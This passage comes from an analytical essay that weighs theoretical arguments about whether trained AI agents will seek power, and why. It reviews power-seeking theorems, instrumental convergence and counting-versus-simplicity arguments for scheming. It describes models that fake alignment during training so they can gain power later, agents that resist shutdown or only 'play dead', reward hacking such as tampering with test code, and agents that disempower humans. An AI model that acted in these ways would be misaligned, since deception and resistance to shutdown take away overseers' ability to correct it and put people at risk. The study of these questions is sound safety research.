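Krakovna agreed that the compatible set does not predict how a network will generalize when the new states are entirely separate from the old ones, but replied that power-seeking could still be predictable. She also thought that motivations of the kind Turner described were themselves compatible goals, broadly understood, and that an agent with them would show some power-seeking, because power-seeking correlates with many of the signals that training reinforces. Turner then accepted that power-seeking was predictable given the assumptions, but disputed the assumptions. He still considered power-seeking reasonably likely, though not because of this argument.

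Turner has the stronger argument about the theorem itself. The nine-tenths figure comes from the same draw that fails to predict where the mouse goes. If that draw misdescribes how learned goals extend to new mazes, there is little reason to rely on it for predictions about shutdown. The maze result does not affect Krakovna's second argument, which does not depend on the draw. But that argument is an informal one about correlations in training, and no theorem gives a probability for it.

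They also disagreed about what it means to learn a goal. Another participant pointed out that the proof requires only that the agent behave optimally for some reward function, not that the network store one. Krakovna accepted this and said she would reword the assumption. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, and that the test is whether assuming one helps predict behaviour beforehand. Krakovna added that she had intended the result for standard reinforcement learning, not for language models, although some version might hold for fine-tuned ones.

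### Environments that resemble the training environment

Gunter and colleagues dropped the assumption that the new situation is entirely separate from training. They asked whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a similar one. They measured similarity by comparing the rewards and transition probabilities of states in the two environments, then those of the states that follow, and so on.

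Their first theorem concerns near-optimal policies for a known reward function. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state too closely resembles shutdown.

The exception covers what they call "playing dead". Suppose the actions that used to lead to shutdown now lead to an almost identical state, from which the agent has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. The two environments can be arbitrarily similar, yet no near-optimal policy in the new one ever reaches real shutdown. The agent goes to the look-alike state, waits there a long time and eventually leaves.

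A second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and needs no reward function. It limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs and the environment change slightly. Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes both theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent can resist shutdown for a time and still meet their definition of safety.

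Neither theorem gives a better account of what training produces than the uniform draw does. The first requires a known reward function, so it does not cover an agent that has learned an unintended goal. The second starts from a policy that training has already selected.

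## The case that the tendency is real but predicts little

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and J. Dmitri Gallow have worked out what we could predict about an agent's choices if training drew its goals at random. Both find a real tendency, but it covers fewer situations than Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests. David Thorstad argues that such a tendency would fall well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity.

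Gallow (2024) objects in *Instrumental Divergence* to Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what getting it would take, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be.

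### A random utility function

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney represents an agent's goals by a utility function, which assigns each final outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and maximizes its expected utility. To model ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney treats the utility function as a random draw from a distribution that meets three conditions:

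- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Regularity: the distribution rules nothing out, so every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- Non-uniformity: the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

Symmetry applies the idea behind orbits to an observer's beliefs. Someone with relevant knowledge should violate it, as the designer who put 70 per cent of the weight on the Shutdown function does. Many distributions meet all three conditions, including some under which the agent almost certainly finds most outcomes worthless. Tarsney counts a preference as convergent only if it holds under all of them. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to follow it as to go against it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to follow it, and absolutely convergent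 if the agent follows it with probability 1.

In this framework, a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

| Relation | Position X gives more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery in Y, and others | more often than Y |
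| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes in Y | at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes in Y | more often than Y |

As an example of interiority, suppose that in Y, three outcomes each have a one-third probability, whatever the agent does. In X, the agent can move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Every agent that is not indifferent gains by moving probability towards an outcome it prefers, so it chooses X, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests that money and computing power are roughly like this. Survival is usually preferred because of inclusion, assuming a living agent could always get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing.

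However, most real choices rule out some outcomes. In the six-state environment, only shutting down leads to Shutdown, so neither option at Start includes the other, and we can compare them only by relabelling outcomes. Relabelling can also count options that make no difference. Suppose one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second action gives more power by permuted inclusion, but the agent chooses it only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which has a probability of 1/2.

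### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no convergent preference ranks every pair of positions. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to show the idea. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each option when the agent uses it optimally.

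| Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

When only one outcome is bad (top row), the agent does best by minimizing the chance of that outcome, and when only one is good (bottom row), it does best by maximizing the chance of reaching it.

Suppose a distribution puts 99 per cent of its weight very close to the permutations of (1, 1, 0) and spreads the rest over all other utility functions. It is symmetric and regular, and an agent whose utility function is drawn from it almost always takes the veto. If the 99 per cent lies close to the permutations of (1, 0, 0) instead, the agent almost always takes the boost. A complete ranking must place one option at least as high as the other, so it makes a false prediction under one of these distributions.

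A numerical measure of power does not help. One natural measure takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give that set, and averages the results. The veto scores 0.69 and the boost 0.65, yet hard-to-please agents still take the boost. Turner and colleagues' POWER ranks all states, but only after we choose a distribution over reward functions. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly, two thirds of agents take the veto. That fraction depends on the uniform draw, and not knowing the agent's goals does not justify choosing it.

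Prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can give an agent higher expected utility, whatever it wants. Suppose the agents in the table can gamble on absolute power instead of taking the veto or the boost, but get their worst outcome if they fail. The hard-to-please agent gambles if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, and the agent in the middle row gambles if its chance is above 75 per cent. The easy-to-please agent never gambles, because the veto already guarantees it a utility of 1.

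A hard-to-please agent whose other options were worth only 0.01 would gamble at any chance above 1 per cent. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they could already expect very good outcomes without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. He thinks convergence may predict relatively little about future AI systems if they live among many powerful rivals, as people do now.

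### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and assigns each complete history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy those desires. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are each as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. This symmetry differs in kind from Tarsney's and makes easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents equally common.

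The histories also include Sia's own actions, so Sia might dislike interrupting a calculation of π to gather resources. Gallow thinks the outcomes of real decisions also include the agent's actions. If so, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, and Tarsney's inclusion and interiority relations never apply.

In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is because reflecting all its desires about their mean reverses every preference, and the reflected desires are just as likely as the originals. Tendencies appear only when there are more actions or when one choice leads to another.

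One tendency is to leave less to chance. An action whose result is certain has the value of a single history, which may be very good or very bad. The value of an action with many possible results is an average over them, so it tends to be near the middle. The certain action is therefore more often either the best or the worst one available.

Suppose Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, one action has a guaranteed result, and two others each spread their probability evenly over four histories. Sia then chooses the first action about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. With three actions, the probability that Sia chooses any given one always lies between 25 and 50 per cent. Gallow proves the lower limit. The upper limit holds because an action must beat both rivals to be chosen, and it beats either one only half the time.

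Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two possible histories it now prefers, while changing them leaves only one possible history. If the values Sia now assigns to these three histories come independently from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

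The strongest effect favours actions that leave more choices for later. For example, suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With ten prizes and the same kind of draw, the first prize is the best one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day with 90 per cent probability. The arithmetic is the same as for Shutdown in the six-state environment.

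Gallow does not count a preference for more choices as power-seeking, because an agent can gain choices without gaining safety or control. Suppose an agent called Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again if it survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably play, even though it might die. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents force it to make decisions. New technology makes the future harder to foresee, so the preference for leaving less to chance counts against developing it.

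A commenter on Gallow's online draft *Instrumental Convergence?* pointed out that any two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other even if almost all of the best plans begin with the same step. Suppose an agent has ten days to turn a dial. It can turn the dial one notch a day, or spend the first day fitting a motor that then turns it ten notches a day. Whether the agent wants the dial as far right or as far left as possible, it will fit the motor, because it can then turn the dial 90 notches instead of 10.

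But if the agent values each complete history independently and has the same number of options each day with or without the motor, the best plan starts with fitting the motor no more often than with any other first step. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the agent values histories independently, an assumption another commenter called unrealistic.

Gallow replied that power-seeking plans gain from being more numerous but lose from being less predictable, and that he did not know which effect would be larger in the commenter's more complicated example. He also asked critics to propose a better distribution. It is more plausible that goals depend on a few features of the world, such as the position of the dial, than that each history has an unrelated value. Gallow's model therefore probably understates the attraction of technology and resources. But this correction assumes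 something about what agents want, and Bostrom's thesis was supposed to need no such assumption.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims. The weakest is that things such as power would help agents with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue them, and the strongest is that many would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Fears of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim. Thorstad notes that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

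The earliest theorem Thorstad discusses, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent adds up its utility across the regions and can move resources between them. If the agent would lose at most 10 units of utility in a region by stripping it and would gain 11 elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. Thorstad accepts this result but rejects the conclusion that the agent would disempower humans. That conclusion requires the agent to care little enough about the region where people live to strip it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. If the agent put enough weight on the human region, it would move resources into it.

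A defender can reply that a large weight may not be enough, because small gains add up. A gain of 0.02 in each of a thousand other regions outweighs a loss of 10 in one. Thorstad answers that designers could limit the agent's total utility, make it averse to risk or forbid certain trade-offs. The dispute is then about whether designers can reliably build such limits into an agent, which the theorem does not address.

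Thorstad objects to the step that Turner and colleagues take after their result about shutdown, where they conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. He argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why an agent would try. He makes a similar complaint about the follow-up theorems of Turner and Tadepalli and of Krakovna and Kramar. The argument does have this gap, but it may be narrower than he suggests, since an agent that prevents people from switching it off has already taken some control away from them. How much more control it would take depends on what it must do to stay on.

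In a thought experiment that Thorstad calls Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Shutdown in the six-state environment became 97 such states, a patient agent would enter Dreamland under 97 per cent of permutations. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, designers therefore have an easy way to make agents harmless. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent would treat the 97 states as much the same, and the fact that shutdown was originally a single state is also little evidence that agents will avoid it.

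One could reply that the differences between the alternatives to shutdown matter to many goals, while the differences between ways of counting sheep do not. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which differences matter to agents rather than on the number of states.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. His results do not assume that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards, and they still give some support to the idea that survival, information and resources are convergent goals. He also considers agents with scruples like those Thorstad describes, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so such agents might still seek power more often than not. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

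The point about scruples holds only if we are ignorant about AI systems, and Thorstad thinks we know more than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do. The refusal shows that the model can recognize the moral objection, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans.

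In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can also gain power without another losing it. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others, and he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw. Gallow accepts the random draw only for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

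## The case that counting goals says nothing about training

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that training is so unlike a random draw of goals that we learn nothing about its results by counting goals. Turner makes the same case in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Both pieces respond to an argument about deceptive AI systems that Carlsmith sets out and partly accepts in *Scheming AIs* (2023). That argument counts goals but does not use the power-seeking theorems.

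### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and expect good performance now to bring more power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Four kinds of model would score well:

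- One wants the coins.
- One wants something that always accompanied the coins in training, such as round gold objects.
- One wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants, say, as many paperclips as possible over all future time, and collects coins because a high score helps it gain power.

The first three need fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could want staples or happiness. According to the "strict" counting argument, more schemers than non-schemers score well, so training will probably produce a schemer unless some other factor favors non-schemers.

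Carlsmith gives this version little weight, because training may favour one kind of model over another. If we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, we can't infer much about where he ate from the fact that his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith also imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the halving would have to remove schemers in particular, even though they behave well in training. Carlsmith's main candidate for a pressure against schemers is the extra reasoning they have to do about their long-term plans and chances of escape, which could lower their scores.

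The counting argument also depends on the assumption that a schemer can protect its goal by scoring highly. Training continues to adjust the schemer's weights, so its goal may change anyway. Carlsmith compares this to stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine rewires your brain to make you stack better and might leave you caring mostly about bricks.

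Carlsmith does give weight to a "hazy" argument that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training would avoid it. The number of ways still matters in this argument. Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, since that requires one peculiar goal. He calls the argument unprincipled, and suspects that he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a person, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

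### The same reasoning applied to addition

Belrose and Pope object that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks cannot learn. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Such a network can do almost anything on new inputs, whereas one that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by this argument training should produce a network that overfits.

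They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers, and each sum is one of 19,999 possible values. A function assigns one of these values to every pair, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves

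19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them adds correctly everywhere. For any unseen problem, every possible answer occurs equally often among these functions. A function drawn from them with equal probability would therefore answer a new problem correctly one time in 19,999. On a thousand new problems we should expect about 0.05 correct answers, yet trained networks do generalize to new sums.

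Counting functions also predicts that larger networks will generalize worse, because they can compute more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, if developers adjust the initial weights and the learning rate to the width. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, so good generalization isn't due to an inability to represent bad functions.

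This refutes the idea that training samples evenly from the functions that fit the data. If it did, no amount of training would help us predict the output for a new input. Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw has the same problem in states that the agent never visited in training.

But the example does not rule out counting under a different measure. Suppose a measure gives the rule of addition a weight of only 10^−4000 and spreads the rest evenly over all functions. After the 992 examples, only about one part in 10^4267 of the evenly spread weight remains, while addition keeps all of its weight. Addition is then favoured by more than 10^266 to 1, so even this tiny extra weight is enough to predict that the network will generalize.

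The examples cannot rule out every wrong rule, though. Suppose a rule adds correctly except when the first number is 7,777. If no training problem starts with that number, this rule fits the data as well as addition does, so training doesn't change the ratio of the two rules' weights.

### Where overfitting and scheming differ

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about scheming in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. An overfitted network fails on new problems like those it was trained on, but a capable schemer solves them whatever its final goal, because correct answers help it avoid detection. Success in training therefore rules out very few long-term goals.

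Byrnes accepts that this reasoning provides negligible evidence about systems that cannot scheme, such as the small networks that play CoinRun. He also accepts that counting makes a network with any ability to deceive look improbable, since almost all networks lack it. But he argues that anyone asking about powerful AI has already assumed that training can overcome those odds. One reviewer had reluctantly rated the essay +9 for its parallel with overfitting, but lowered the rating to +1 because of Byrnes's comment.

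The difference explains why ordinary tests might fail to expose a schemer, but the strict argument still fails. If the training data leave the relative weights of schemers and honest models unchanged, the answer depends on their initial weights, which counting possible goals doesn't determine. Ten thousand long-term goals could together have less weight than one short-term goal that training tends to reach early.

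Another commenter replied that overfitting looks unlikely today partly because researchers spent years finding methods to prevent it. Without those methods, people should have expected several failures first, and nobody yet has equivalent methods against scheming. This is a fair warning about relying on the success of modern training. But those methods can't fully explain why networks generalize, because even a poorly tuned network often does better than chance on new inputs, while a function picked uniformly at random from those that fit the training data does not. Still, researchers could improve their methods against overfitting because they could measure it on held-out data, and they would have no such simple measure of scheming if schemers passed the same tests as honest models.

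The dispute returned in 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that many goals could lead an AI system to act kindly in some situations, and that most of these goals would have terrible results once the system pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that one could say this about any behaviour. Their example is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous, but we do not suspect a plot without specific evidence of one.

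The cookie example shows that nobody sensible gives every possible goal equal weight. But we trust the colleague mainly because we already know a lot about people, and the cookies add little to that. For AI systems, Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of people who use them every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Both sides would expect present systems to behave in a friendly way, so this behaviour is weak evidence for either view.

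Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. A commenter who agreed that both of Carlsmith's arguments were weak thought this far too confident, and suggested that developers might accidentally reward deceit. The criticism is right, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, and a figure as low as 0.1 per cent also needs evidence that training doesn't produce schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, including a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would need to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Their figure also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, which assumes that training has already produced a goal-directed model that understands its situation.

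### Whether a network has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which says to assign equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. They reject the principle because the probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The philosopher Michael Huemer applies it only to whatever explains everything else. Someone who follows him might still count goals rather than functions, on the grounds that a network's goal explains its behaviour.

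This defence requires what Belrose and Pope call goal realism. On that view, an AI system has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve it, so changing the slot's contents redirects the whole system. The opposing view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many habits that are active in different situations. On this view, a goal is a summary of the network's behaviour, so there is no separate goal for training to select.

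One of their reasons for preferring reductionism, which they take from Beren Millidge, is that a general-purpose engine is inefficient. It must keep information it doesn't need for its present goal in case that information is useful for another, and it cannot take shortcuts that work for only one task.

They also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it. A hospital planner might use a language model to suggest N plans and a second network to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, the chosen plan might be for staff to clean the operating room for ever and never operate. That plan exploits a flaw in the estimates, whereas a plan to blackmail the management into cancelling all operations would score badly because it looks nothing like a safe medical plan. More search therefore does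 not make the planner scheme to avoid lawsuits.

The example shows that searching for a high score is not enough to make a system pursue a goal in every way it can. But the result depends on a scoring network that has learned only what past medical plans looked like. A system trained on long tasks that required it to foresee and overcome obstacles might score plans quite differently.

Belrose and Pope take their last example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. They reply that the frog has no such precise inner goal. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

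This answers the worry only where those situations resemble the ones in training. If someone fills the pond with black beads, it matters which way the frog snaps, whatever we say about its goals. The same problem arises without any talk of goals for policies P and Q in the six-state environment, because they behave identically at Junction and differently at Start. Reductionism therefore removes a reason for counting goals, but training still leaves some behaviour undetermined.

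Belrose and Pope attack a view that Carlsmith does not hold. Their image of the slot comes from his description of other people's analyses, and he thinks it quite likely that a model's goals will be "messy" and hard to separate from its abilities. In his report, he assumes that models make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which a system could do without a separate slot. A commenter on the essay made the related point that developers will deliberately build systems with goals in the ordinary sense, and some of those goals will be unintended.

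### Reward as a training signal

Turner makes another argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which deals with policy-gradient methods, where reward scales the updates. Suppose developers press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are mostly for recognizing and moving rubbish, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later discover that the button causes the updates. But if the robot pressed the button, it would be trained to press buttons, which would interfere with clearing rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it.

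Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about genetic fitness.

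Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, estimates how good every state is and passes these estimates back to earlier states until they settle. If taking a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. Turner argues that such guarantees do not apply to real agents, which cannot try everything.

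A participant in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* objected that the thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that learns from experience. Suppose a network receives its past rewards as an input and must find out in each episode which of two levers gives reward. Training would then favour a network that looks for reward and pursues it. This is a good objection to any general claim that trained agents will not pursue reward, but it does not refute the weaker claim that a network need not pursue the reward it was trained on.

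Turner has since revised part of his view. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), he admits that he had overlooked how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. They have the concept of reward, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. Their training text also includes claims that clever AI systems try to get reward, and they may come to act that way. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

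The same essay separates reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. Turner classifies nearly all the cheating seen so far as specification gaming. Some readers thought the distinction was too sharp. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already seek reward in a weak sense, because they will do strange things that training never rewarded, including tampering with test code, to count as having solved the task. If that tendency grew, it could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward.

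In the 2024 memo, Turner writes that believing in reward as the target led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving his theorems. He calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", naming both papers. The criticism about reward applies mainly to the 2021 paper, because we cannot infer from facts about optimal agents what a network will do if it need not pursue its reward. It applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's paper, since retargetability does not require the network to value the reward. When Turner announced that paper online, he thought it had a chance of applying to realistic training. In the memo he dismisses it for a different reason. Even if most functions have some property, training will not necessarily find one that has it.

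The memo's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Turner argues that counting provides almost no evidence that scaling up language models, with light training on human feedback, will produce schemers. He does not argue that alignment is easy, and he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He still worries about people turning models into agents for large projects, about competition to automate economic decisions, and about misuse by governments.

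Turner also says that a better argument would have to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming, taking into account how many settings of the weights produce each function. He considers this much harder than counting functions, and doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to do it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends counting arguments, replied that his own arguments had always been about parameters or computer programs.

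## The case for counting network parameters instead of goals

Hubinger agrees with Belrose, Pope and Turner that counting functions is a mistake. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he illustrates the mistake with a learner given data points that lie on a straight line. Counting functions makes memorizing the points seem likelier than learning the line, because only one straight line passes through them but there are countless ways to memorize them. Hubinger argues that many different programs implement the line, and we can make as many more as we like by adding code comments that do nothing, so counting programs instead makes the line seem likelier.

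### An example with 20 states

Suppose an environment has 20 states, each containing one object. The objects are five blue circles, five red squares, five blue squares and five red circles. Exactly ten of the objects carry a reward, and there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten. During training the agent visits only the blue circles and the red squares, and it finds a reward at every blue circle and none at the red squares. One simple rule that fits is that blue objects carry the reward.

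A learner that gives every pattern the same weight learns almost nothing about the other ten states. Five of those must carry a reward, and there are 252 ways to choose them. The blue rule is one of these patterns, so its probability is 1 in 252.

Suppose now that the blue rule gets half the prior weight and the other half is spread evenly over all 184,756 patterns. The rule was certain to match what the agent saw, while a pattern picked at random had a chance of 252 in 184,756, or about 1 in 733. The odds for the rule therefore rise from even to about 733 to 1. If the rule had started with only 1 per cent of the weight, its odds would still end above 7 to 1.

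A rule that rewards circles also fits the same ten observations, but it disagrees with the blue rule about every unvisited state. If the two rules split the first half of the prior equally, they remain equally likely after training, and each is about 367 times as likely as an arbitrary pattern. If blue starts with 40 per cent and circles with 10 per cent, the ratio is 4 to 1 both before and after training. The data have eliminated nearly all of the arbitrary patterns, but only the prior weights separate the two simple rules. More visits to the same ten states would not change the ratio, but one visit to a blue square would rule out one of the two rules.

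In a 2022 talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses a similar example from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Shape and colour work equally well in training, but Hubinger says networks consistently classify by colour, which he attributes to inductive bias.

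### Why a count of programs favours simple rules

The weights in the example were assumed, but they can be derived by counting programs. Suppose every program is 30 bits long. A program that applies the blue rule needs five particular bits and never uses the other 25, so 2²⁵ programs, or about 34 million, apply it. A program that stores a table of rewards needs 25 particular bits, five to mark it as a table and 20 to record which states carry a reward, so 2⁵ = 32 programs contain any given table. The 252 tables that fit the training data are contained in a total of 8,064 programs, and programs that apply the blue rule outnumber these by about 4,000 to 1.

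A rule that fixes *k* bits of a program accounts for 2⁻ᵏ of all programs of a given length, so each extra fixed bit halves that share. The Solomonoff prior extends this idea to programs of any length, using a universal computer that reads a program whose bits come from coin flips.

Steven Byrnes calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". The list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, the text "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "the goal is", the computer takes whatever comes next in its memory as the goal. A program that picks its goal at random can therefore be simpler than one that specifies a particular goal.

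The equivalence also answers a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Belrose and Pope say an argument from simplicity would predict overfitting, because an overfitted network could give the same output for every input outside its training set, and nothing is simpler than a constant. But such a network must still get the training examples right. In their addition example, storing the answers to 992 problems one by one takes about 14,200 bits, and a program that adds can be far shorter, so a prior that favours short programs favours addition.

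### From simple rules to simple goals

Hubinger applies this reasoning to three kinds of model that understand what their developers want and behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built into it. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do that. A deceptively aligned model is what Carlsmith calls a schemer. Hubinger compares them, respectively, to three people who follow the Bible: Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to obey it; and Blaise Pascal, who would rather do something else but fears hell. As a first pass, he counts one Jesus, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

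He then gives a version based on length. Suppose a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Any capable model needs roughly the same picture and procedure, so models differ in how many bits their objectives take. The internally aligned model's objective takes more bits as what the developers want gets more complex. The deceptive model needs only the simplest objective that concerns the long term, such as having as many gold coins as possible. As developers ask for more complicated things, the deceptive model's objective should eventually take fewer bits than the aligned model's, which favors deception.

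The argument is weaker where the training objective is simple. Hubinger guessed that language models trained only to predict text would not become deceptive, mainly because prediction is a simple objective. He expected the right objective to be harder to learn once developers fine-tuned the models on human approval.

Hubinger expresses the advantage of deceptive models in bits. At 10 bits, deceptive models would have about 1,000 times the weight of the others, and he thought a modest measure, such as combining several models, might be enough to compensate. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

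In the 20-state environment, developers could find out which rule an agent had learned by showing it a blue square. A capable schemer would pass such tests, so any judgement about whether a model was a schemer or aligned would depend only on the prior weight given to each. Both sides can accept that training favours simple solutions and still disagree about whether the simple goals it favours are the ones developers intended.

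The reviewer who had first praised the essay for its parallel with overfitting gave an example in which training selected the wanted policy. Agents trained on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end, learned to run to the end rather than to the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agents learned to go for the coin. A vast number of odd policies would also have fitted those levels, but they seem more complicated than going for the coin. Another commenter replied that under any reasonable weighting, the unwanted ways of generalizing from training still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why the same reasoning did not rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover.

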